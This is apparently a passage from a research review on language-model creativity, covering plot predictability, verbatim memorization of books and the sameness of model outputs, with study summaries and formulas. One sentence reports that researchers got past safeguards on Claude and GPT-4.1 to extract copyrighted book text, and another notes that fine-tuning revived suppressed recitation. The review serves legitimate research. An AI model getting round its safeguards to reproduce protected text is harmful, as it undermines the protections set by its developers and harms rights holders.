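A high score means the model rarely produced the segment. Early cuts count for more, because a plot development that the model can guess from a short opening is especially predictable. Human-written stories scored more than six points higher than LLaMA-3's. When GPT-4 wrote the alternative continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television summaries and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, so the two models shared many plot developments.

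In one published example, segments score either 13.8 or 3.0. A segment scores 13.8 if it never reappears, a value set by a small floor that avoids taking the log of zero, and 3.0 if it reappears in one of the 20 continuations at each cut. Reappearing just once per cut therefore lowers a segment's score by more than ten points, so a story's average mostly reflects how many of its segments never reappear. Xu and colleagues also built a story by sampling 100 options for each segment and keeping the highest-scoring one. It reached a human level when they scored it with 20 continuations per cut, but fell 6.4 points short of the human story with 100. The scores correlated at 0.55 with how surprising four human judges found the segments, so they do have some meaning for readers.

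The human comparison has a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues compared both model-written and human-written stories with continuations by models. The results show that models seldom predict what people write, but not that 20 people continuing the same story would differ more from each other than 20 model runs do.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) collected human stories written for the same Reddit prompt within 15 minutes of each other, so that the writers had little chance to copy. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write stories for the same prompts. A judge saw one story and decided which of two others was closer to it in plot and theme. In the largest comparison, which was automated, chance would give 50%. For most models, a second story by the same model won between 80% and 90% of the time. When the first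 story was by a person, another person's story won only 30.8% of the time, so two people given the same prompt usually wrote stories less alike than a person and a model did. This supports Xu and colleagues' finding with a proper human baseline, at least for short amateur fiction.

### Predicting endings and next chapters

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stopped stories after each sentence and had the language model Qwen3-32B write 100 possible endings. A smaller model judged whether each ending matched what really happened. When the stopping point was in the last fifth of a story, 61% of the predicted endings were wrong for stories from *The New Yorker*, compared with 22% for stories by leading language models.

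Memorization can't explain the gap, because it would have made these *New Yorker* stories easier to predict. Qwen may have seen some of them in training, since they were not chosen to postdate it and include one by John Updike from the 1950s. The judging is a bigger weakness, because the judge model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 68.3% of endings. However, two annotators agreed with each other just 70.5% of the time.

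The models wrote predictable endings partly by default. When Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan each story from the structure of a published one, including what to withhold from the reader, the share of wrong guesses in the last fifth rose from 14% to 34%, still far below 61%. Aaron, whose project Hyperstition AI generated 500 novel-length books, also found that models finish stories in the most obvious way by default, and that pages of writing advice and several rounds of editing made the results only half-decent.

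For stories that a model cannot have read, there is better evidence that it can predict the mood than the plot. In *Modeling Story Expectations*, Fong, Gui and Yang (2024) used a model whose training data ended in October 2023 and 937 online books whose chapters appeared from December 2023 onward. They had the model write 50 versions of each next chapter and compared the average of those versions with the real chapter. The two were related on all 15 features measured. The model's versions explained about 30% of the variation in how positive the real chapter was, but only 4% of the variation in how far it resolved the plot.

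Fong and colleagues also asked 263 people what they expected from short stories made for the study, which no fan community could have discussed. A model's continuations explained 37% of the variation between chapters in how positive readers expected the next chapter to be. This capable model agreed with readers without having seen any readers' predictions, a possibility Thoutt's network was too weak to test. But the agreement was only about mood, and the continuations poorly reflected how unsure readers were, so they are better evidence of the average expectation than of the range of theories people might hold.

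### A controlled test

A decisive experiment needs two models that differ only in whether they trained on the fans' discussion. Generating enough text would be easy by comparison. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), four checkpoints of one 32-billion-parameter model, a base model and three stages of its post-training, continued 3,500 stories from four cut points each, with five attempts per cut point. This produced 70,000 continuations per checkpoint and took roughly a day for each on two high-end chips, at about 2.4 stories a minute. However, all four checkpoints share the same pre-training text, so comparing them can show the effect of post-training but not of training on a forum's discussion.

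Removing the forum's text from a trained model is unreliable. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes work that erased Harry Potter content from a 7-billion-parameter model with about an hour of computing on one chip. Later researchers found that no such method made a model behave as if it had never learned the material. Training from scratch on restricted text is safer, but it takes far more computing and often produces a weaker model.

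A cheaper option would be to start with an open base model whose training ended before the story began. Researchers would train one copy further on the story and the fans' posts, and another on the story and an equal amount of unrelated forum text. This might exaggerate the fans' influence, since their posts would be concentrated late in training, but it would still show whether the influence exists and which theories it affects.

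The researchers should list the theories before they generate any text. *Reaction or Speculation* (2021) collected tweets about *Your Turn to Kill*, a Japanese television series about serial murders in an apartment building. Viewers posted guesses about the next victim and the culprit. Dated posts like these show how popular each theory was before the finale. The tweets often linked to blogs and YouTube videos, so the comparison model's training data must exclude those as well as the tweets.

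Researchers could measure foreshadowing by asking people who know the story but have never visited the forum to write down their predictions. If many of them arrive at the same theory independently, the story probably foreshadows it. The list of fan theories should also include decoys, plausible theories that nobody posted, to show how often judges find a match by chance.

Judges would then read the continuations in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, and mark the theories each one contains. Each continuation would need several judges because the annotators in *Spoiler Alert* often disagreed. Researchers would need about 160 continuations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 55% in the earlier example, at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would also need several pairs of models, since two training runs can differ by chance.

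Each model should write some continuations from a plain request and others from a request for an ending most readers wouldn't expect, to distinguish its default answer from the range of answers it can give.

The experiment can measure the fans' influence even if the author never finishes the story, because it compares the two models only with each other. With a real ending published after training, it could also test whether the models follow the fans when the fans are wrong. The ideal story would therefore be a mystery whose fans confidently named the wrong culprit.

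## How much of a model's output is copied from its training text

Some language models can recite whole books almost word for word, yet most of the long sentences they write are new. Neither fact is enough to establish whether a model got its ideas from other people, though people cite the first to show that models only copy and the second to show that they don't. To find out where the ideas came from, researchers have to search for ideas that reappear in different words, which is much harder than searching for matching text.

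### Reciting long passages

A model has memorized a passage if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store the passage in some form. Researchers can't read the passage directly from the weights, so they try to extract it by prompting the model and checking whether it outputs the passage. In the standard test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly.

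Fifty tokens is about 37 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorization, since models in the deletion experiment described earlier could often complete the last 25 tokens of passages that the researchers had removed. A failed test is also weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a passage, because a different prompt might have worked.

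A passage is easier to extract from a model if it is repeated in the training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and found that many of the copied runs were license notices and standard pieces of code. One 64-token run from a software license occurs about 45,000 times in the training data. Most models' training data is secret, so researchers often use a book's popularity to estimate how often its text is repeated there. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models reproduced more text from more popular books.

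Larger models also copy more. For each token in a text, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also appears in the training data. The average was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model and 6.2 for the largest. The largest model's average rose to 7.6 when it started from the first 100 tokens of a training document, so a longer prompt can also increase copying. The average for new text written by people was 4.7.

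Some cases are much more extreme than these averages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of several books and a few in their entirety, although the amount varied widely by book. Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards first with Claude and GPT-4.1.

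Harry Potter is an atypical book. Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their 13 titles because the Llama model had memorized them, but most attempts still recovered 10% or less of the text.

### Book memorization coverage

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested models with a prompt closer to an ordinary writing request than asking them to recite a book. They cut 81 copyrighted books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length. They then gave a model the summary and asked for an excerpt in the author's style. GPT-4o in its released form never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

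Next they fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (trained the finished models a little further) on summaries and excerpts from one author's books. They tested the models only on books left out of this training. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced long stretches of books by other authors, and the longest run in a single answer exceeded 460 words. The models must have learned these passages in their original training.

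To measure how much of a book came out, Liu and colleagues collected 100 answers for each excerpt and looked for matches anywhere in the book. Their measure is book memorization coverage:

$$\text{bmc@}k = \frac{\text{number of words in the book that lie in a match of at least } k \text{ words}}{\text{number of words in the book}}$$

They set $k$ to 5 and dropped any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt. On this measure, fine-tuned models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of a book.

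Cooper, who worked on both earlier studies of whole books, considers the measure invalid. Five words are too few to rule out coincidence, since anyone might write "two cups on the table". In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer contained a matching run of more than 20 words.

The summaries are another problem because they contain names, events and their order. In an example Cooper made up, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. If a model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", it matches eight words of the imaginary book. The measure counts all eight because no five of them appear in a row in the summary. A good writer who had never seen the book might write the same sentence.

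*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* now includes a breakdown by length, which Cooper had found missing:

| | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of a book | 48.5% | 35.2% |
| Share of it from runs of 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

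Runs long enough to meet the usual standard therefore cover only about 3% of an average book in the first column and less than 1% in the second. The share is much higher for some books. For example, runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. When they compared answers about one book with an unrelated book, average coverage was 11.1%. That is well below their main results but higher than the 7.4% that the original GPT-4o scored on the books it had summaries of. Fine-tuning on novels probably makes a model write more like a novelist, and so match any novel more often.

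This check can't detect leaks from the summaries, because the answers responded to summaries of a different book. Cooper wants a control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. If a model covered 30% of those books, then 30% coverage of an older book wouldn't be evidence of memorization. The long runs are good evidence of memorization, but until someone runs this control, the headline figure of 85% to 90% is not a reliable estimate of how much of a book a model can recite.

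A model can memorize text that doesn't appear in its default answers. Liu and colleagues found runs of up to 2,680 copied words in the output of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Post-training suppressed most of this recitation, but fine-tuning on Murakami brought much of it back. A writer who fine-tunes a model on one author's style could therefore get another author's sentences without asking for them. The fine-tuned models also sometimes recited a different passage from the one summarized. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the runs longer than 20 words came from another part of the same book, often one with similar content.

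However, a model that can recite a book may still write a given answer without copying. The original GPT-4o had the text of *Coraline* stored in its weights, but when given a summary of the opening, it wrote its own, rather overwrought version. Checking for copying therefore requires comparing the answer with a source.

### Short phrases

Most copying studies look at much shorter runs of words. They calculate the share of a text's *n*-grams, or runs of $n$ words, that are absent from the training data. Any two-word run in this sentence has probably appeared before, but the whole sentence probably hasn't. Because the share depends on the length of the run, it needs to be compared with the share for text written by people.

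An early comparison favored the models for long runs. According to *How much do language models copy from their training data* (2021), people's text contained more new two-word and three-word runs than the models' text, but the models' text contained more new runs of over six words. Merrill and colleagues found the opposite with the largest Pythia model, which had far more training data:

| Length of run | New runs in the model's text | New runs in people's text |
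|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model did not reuse ten-token runs from its training data very often, but it did so more than people did (7% of runs compared with 2%). Merrill and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the earlier work because they used a larger model and more data. The comparison also depends on which human text is used. They first used text held back from the same collection as the training data, but a quarter of those documents shared a 50-token run with the training data, so people appeared to copy more than the model. The table instead uses posts and scientific papers written after the collection was complete.

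Low temperature increases copying. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of the model's ten-token runs were new. Low temperature makes the model choose familiar phrases more often, just as it made the model choose the doctor more often in the mystery example.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine many match lengths into one score, the Creativity Index. For each minimum length $L$, they calculate the share of words in a text that don't belong to any run of $L$ or more words found on the web. If matches of at least five words cover 40 words of a 100-word paragraph, its share at $L = 5$ is 60%. If matches of at least ten words cover 10 words, its share at $L = 10$ is 90%. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of lengths.

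Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. In fiction, the gap grew from 52.2% to 102.5% when Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, so some of the models' text was reworded from existing text. The human texts included published novels and famous speeches, which are unusually well written, so most people might not beat the models by as much.

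*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when models answer everyday requests, they reproduce moderately long strings of text from the internet more often than people do. In the worst cases, nearly all of an answer was already online, often in pieces from several pages.

A text can also score well by being bad. Padmakumar, Chen and Pan (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore combine the share of new runs, $O$, with a quality score, $Q$:

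$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2OQ}{O+Q}$$

A text with originality $O = 0.9$ and quality $Q = 0.1$ gets a combined score of only 0.18, while a text that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. Changes to the prompt or the sampling made stories and poems more original but lower in quality. Larger models and post-trained ones had higher combined scores. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1%, because post-training can make phrases more conventional and still improve the combined score by raising quality.

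Searches for exact wording can miss copied text. Liu and colleagues searched two huge collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted from language models. About 90% of those over 150 words were absent if every character had to match, but only about 13% were absent when the search ignored capitals and punctuation.

These measures reveal little about whether a model repeats a consensus, because people who share an idea rarely express it in the same words. A model that always named the forum's favorite suspect, but in new wording each time, would have a low rate of copying. The rate could also be high for a new solution if the model wrote it in stock phrases.

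### Ideas in new words

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics the experts knew well. Gupta and Pruthi generated these with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a published system whose proposals other experts had rated as more novel than people's. The other 14 were examples that the developers of that system and of another, The AI Scientist, had showcased.

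Gupta and Pruthi told their reviewers to assume plagiarism, whereas earlier reviewers had judged novelty without suspecting it. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a large part of it combined two or three. They then checked every score of 4 or 5 by writing to the earlier papers' authors.

The authors confirmed such scores for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% including cases where nobody could reach the authors. The experts considered only two of the 50 completely original. In one confirmed case, the proposal had a "resonance graph" where the earlier paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method matched just as closely.

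This study comes closest to measuring copied ideas, which Mossel's plagiarism argument didn't do, but it doesn't show that models copy more than researchers do, because no human proposals went through the same search. Experts who assume plagiarism may find it too easily, and in four cases researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. The experts also picked three of five proposals to review, and might have picked the ones that looked familiar. Even without these problems, 12 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

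A proposal that matches a published method also wasn't necessarily copied from Claude's training text. The system that wrote the 36 new proposals first searched for relevant papers and gave them to Claude, so Claude could have taken the method from one of those. It might also have arrived at the method independently, as researchers often do. The study is therefore better evidence that many of the ideas weren't new than that Claude had memorized them.

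Software often fails to find the source of a copied idea. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals and then tested several detectors. GPT-4o recognized the match 89.0% of the time when it was given the proposal and its source together, 68.5% when it had to find the source with a search engine, and only 32.7% when it had to rely on memory. Claude's success rate from memory was 1.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, identified none of the 36 proposals it received. A model's failure to find an earlier version of an idea is therefore weak evidence that the idea is new, and mathematicians have already found some supposedly new AI answers in old papers.

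### Tracing an answer to training documents

When training data is public, researchers can search it for similar meaning instead of shared words. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, this way. They turned each piece of output and training text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the training passage closest to each output. They divided the similarity between the two by the typical value for new text written by people. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as a person's would be, and a higher score means it is closer.

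SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a document that a person had started, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both scored higher when they wrote without a prompt, which fits the idea that a detailed request moves a model away from its most typical text. Correct solutions to school math problems were also relatively close to the training data, but there are few sensible ways to write them. The largest model in the study had only 1.7 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for current commercial models.

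Davydov and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions gave answers further from the training data than base models did, even among answers marked correct. This is hard to interpret because an answer can be further from the training data without being a better idea. In their example, the question was what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer was that it passes through. The base model replied that swallowing gum isn't harmful and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained model warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51, where a lower score means further from the training data.

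A training document that resembles a model's answer may have had no effect on it. Researchers estimate a document's effect without retraining the model by using influence functions, which approximate how the model's output would change if the document had slightly more or less weight in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential texts were more often related to the prompt by an abstract theme than by shared wording.

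*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) compared factual questions with math problems that take several steps. For factual questions, the training documents that most influenced the model's output often contained the answer. For the math problems they usually didn't, but many showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or a piece of code, and the same document often influenced the answers to several problems of one type. This is good evidence that models don't simply look up such answers, although a model that applies a standard method from its sources to new numbers hasn't invented anything.

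Influence functions are less suited to tracing a popular opinion. Like the single-document tests described earlier, they can give every post in a discussion a low score even when the discussion as a whole determined the model's answer.

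## Whether models give the same few answers, and compared with what

Tracing an idea to its source is hard, so many researchers instead measure how often models give the same answer to a request that has many good ones. They mostly agree that models do this a lot, but disagree about how remarkable it is, largely because they compare the models with different things.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a motto, that users had sent to GPT-4 models. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and describe 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with a temperature of 1 and top-*p* sampling at 0.9.

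To compare answers, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two answers with lists $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert}$$

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and answers to two unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity among each model's 50 answers to a request, and the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about wealth and self-help.

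Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two groups, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-*p* sampling, a method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training.

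### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, gave the time request to 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 50 times each. They had Claude Fable 5 read all 750 answers and note what each one compared time to, which avoids embeddings. They did the same with 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

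| Time is compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. In both sets, one metaphor dominates, the weaver ranks below second, and many others, such as a glacier or a calligrapher, are rare.

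This corrects the description in *Artificial Hivemind*, but it hardly makes the models look more varied. Many of the rarer metaphors come from five models that tended to offer several options. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. However, time was a favorable example for showing uniformity. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, including love, travel and food, and time was among the least varied on most of their measures of similarity.

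Their more important criticism is that the baseline uses answers to unrelated requests. Those answers have no topic or format in common, so the answers of any group that stays on topic, including a group of people, will look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, so a score of 0.8 is poor evidence that two answers share an idea.

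Part of the effect remains against the stricter baseline. In the min-*p* test, 61.2% of pairs passed 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But this doesn't show that models are more alike than people are. The baseline leaves out every pair that shares an idea, so any group in which some members share ideas would exceed it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

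Another measure in *Artificial Hivemind* has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, took the 50 most similar, and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent human writers.

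Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording a request makes the answers more varied, using five rewordings on 12 topics. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It more than tripled one measure of how many dimensions the embeddings spread over. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that the labeling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The rewordings clearly made the usual answer less common, but it is unknown whether they produced more ideas, or good ones.

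Both papers find that models rely heavily on one answer. They disagree about whether there is a second cluster, how much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, and whether the remedy has to involve training. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the first disagreement affects the last, because a prompt can bring out metaphors already in the tail, but only a change to the models could add a third metaphor to a pool of just two. The second half of that argument is weak, because a model that never offers a third metaphor by default may still write one when a user asks for something unusual.

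Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly. They revised their paper on October 6, 2026, about a week after the critique appeared, but did not cite it. In the revised version, they still describe two clusters and call for solutions in training, though they acknowledge that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

### How the measure and the baseline change the result

Embedding similarity is a rough measure of how similar readers find two answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. Their ratings correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and at 0.61 with a method that uses the same embedding model but matches the answers sentence by sentence. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

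Different measures can show opposite trends. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared models released over three years and found that their answers had become less diverse, as measured by embeddings. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from 2024 to 2026 and also found that the average embedding distance between models had shrunk, by 10%, but the sentence-level distance had grown by 9.6%. Twenty-one of their measures of difference between models changed significantly, and 14 of those increased.

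Many of those measures concern style, such as how models open and close their answers, so they are weak evidence about ideas. The sentence-level result is more relevant, and it is enough to cast doubt on the claim that models are converging on the same ideas. The evidence that each model increasingly repeats itself is stronger, since 17 of the 22 within-model measures of difference that changed significantly went down.

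How much agreement should one expect from models that work independently? Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this has no neutral answer. They study questions with right and wrong answers, where the arithmetic is simplest. If two models are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and are otherwise independent, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

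$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions on a test correctly, and their results match on 70.5% of them. The formula predicts 58%, so they seem to agree far too much. Now suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Questions | Each model is right | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All treated alike | 70% | 58.0% |
| Easy half | 95% | 90.5% |
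| Hard half | 45% | 50.5% |
| Average of the two halves | 70% | 70.5% |

The excess agreement has vanished, although the models' answers haven't changed. Jo and colleagues found something similar in real data from 72 models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Once they allowed for question difficulty, most of the apparent correlations between models shrank, and some became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models were independent. Researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them became indistinguishable from noise. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which could answer some questions that OpenAI's could not. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible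 enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under several of them. For free text, however, they say it is unclear what a suitable statistical baseline would be. Human answers to the same request are the obvious substitute, but researchers then have to decide which humans to compare with.

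### Models compared with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, made the comparison missing from *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a dataset in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt. They then had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times. They used the same embedding model and sampling settings as Jiang and colleagues.

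| Two answers to the same prompt, written by | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because one person can't answer the same prompt 50 times as if for the first time. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than the people's. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherently outside English.

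The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which may have affected the results. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between a single model and the people barely changed, but they did not repeat the comparison between different models with the shortened answers. They also tested no commercial models.

Even so, this is good evidence that the similarity doesn't come only from answering the same prompt, because the people answered the same prompts. It also suggests that the critique's stricter baseline was somewhat too strict. Its pairs of model answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, while the people here averaged 0.657 even though some of them presumably had the same idea. The prompts differ, so the exact figures aren't closely comparable, but a shared writing style among models would explain the difference.

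In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted how many answers were different instead of measuring embedding similarity. They treated two answers as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names did not count as new. They labeled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model to make the same judgment, which it did correctly on 79 of 100 new pairs. Then they asked 20 models for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts. The leading models of the time mostly gave two or three different answers out of ten.

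Eight of the researchers wrote answers to 100 of these prompts. They all came from one institution, so they were probably less varied than the public, yet their answers were more diverse than those of most leading models. This again compares several people with a single model, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to ask one chatbot ten times or ten colleagues once each, but is less informative about models in general.

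In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, counting each model as one participant. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, another for a chain of associations, and the third for ten unrelated words. Because the answers are short lists, a shared prose style can't make them look alike.

The models were individually at least as original as the people, but as a group they were much less varied, even when Wenger and Kenett kept just one model from each of seven developers. Any secret chatbot use by the people would have made the human answers more alike, so it can't explain the gap. Telling the models to be more creative narrowed the gap only slightly.

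These studies use different tasks and measures, and they agree with the comparison of Reddit stories described earlier. It is fairly safe to conclude that models' default answers are less varied than people's. How much less depends on the task. Most of the models tested are no longer the best available.

### One good idea or many different ones

Originality tests score each participant separately, so they can't detect when everyone gives the same original answer. This may not matter to a user who asks once, but it matters to someone who keeps asking or to a field whose members consult the same model.

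NoveltyBench combines the two concerns in one score. It assumes that after each answer, a user asks for another with probability $p$, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing. For ten answers, the score is

$$\text{utility}=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p^{\,i-1}n_iu_i$$

where $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it is a repeat. A model that gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 8, scores only 1.8. A model that gives ten different answers with a quality of 5 scores 5. If the user asked just once, the first model would win by 8 to 5.

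| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest model gave the most varied answers, but so many of them were poor that it scored below GPT-4o. The small Gemma model got the highest score of all 20. Within a family, larger models often gave less varied answers. Davey and colleagues similarly found that the better a model translated into a language, the more repetitive it was in that language compared with people.

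The utility scores depend on another language model's judgment of quality, so small differences in score mean little. Jiang and colleagues found that such judges agree less with people when the answers are similar in quality, as they often are for open-ended requests.

The same trade-off appears when people write with a model's help. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than those who worked alone, but their stories were more similar to each other. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports a related experiment by Padmakumar and He on argumentative essays. People who used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model post-trained on human feedback, wrote essays that were more similar to each other and less diverse in content.

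Each writer in the story experiment had a good reason to use the model, and the loss of variety showed only in the collection as a whole. Similarly, if 100 researchers all get the same good suggestion, the group has only one idea. They could regain some variety by using different models. In the multilingual study, the average similarity between two answers was 0.857 when they came from the same model and 0.750 when they came from different models, still well above the human figure of 0.657.

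### Why sameness is not evidence of consensus

If two models give the same answer far more often than two people would, they may have learned it from the same community, they may have picked up the same habit in post-training, or one may have trained on text that the other wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention several of these possibilities and say that their study can't distinguish them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that the usual training objectives may by themselves push models toward a small set of likely responses.

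The mystery novel from earlier shows how sameness and consensus can differ. Readers' guesses split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% among the four suspects, so the probability that two randomly chosen readers agree is $0.6^2+0.25^2+0.1^2+0.05^2$, or 43.5%.

| Who answers | Two answers agree | More alike than readers? | Readers' favorite comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that matches the readers' shares | 43.5% | No | Yes |
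| Model that names the doctor 95% of the time | About 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Model that names the gardener 95% of the time | About 90% | Yes | No |

The first model could have taken every answer from the forum and still show nothing unusual on a test for sameness. The third would fail that test badly, even though only 5% of readers believe the answer it gives. Only the second model both repeats itself and gives the majority's answer.

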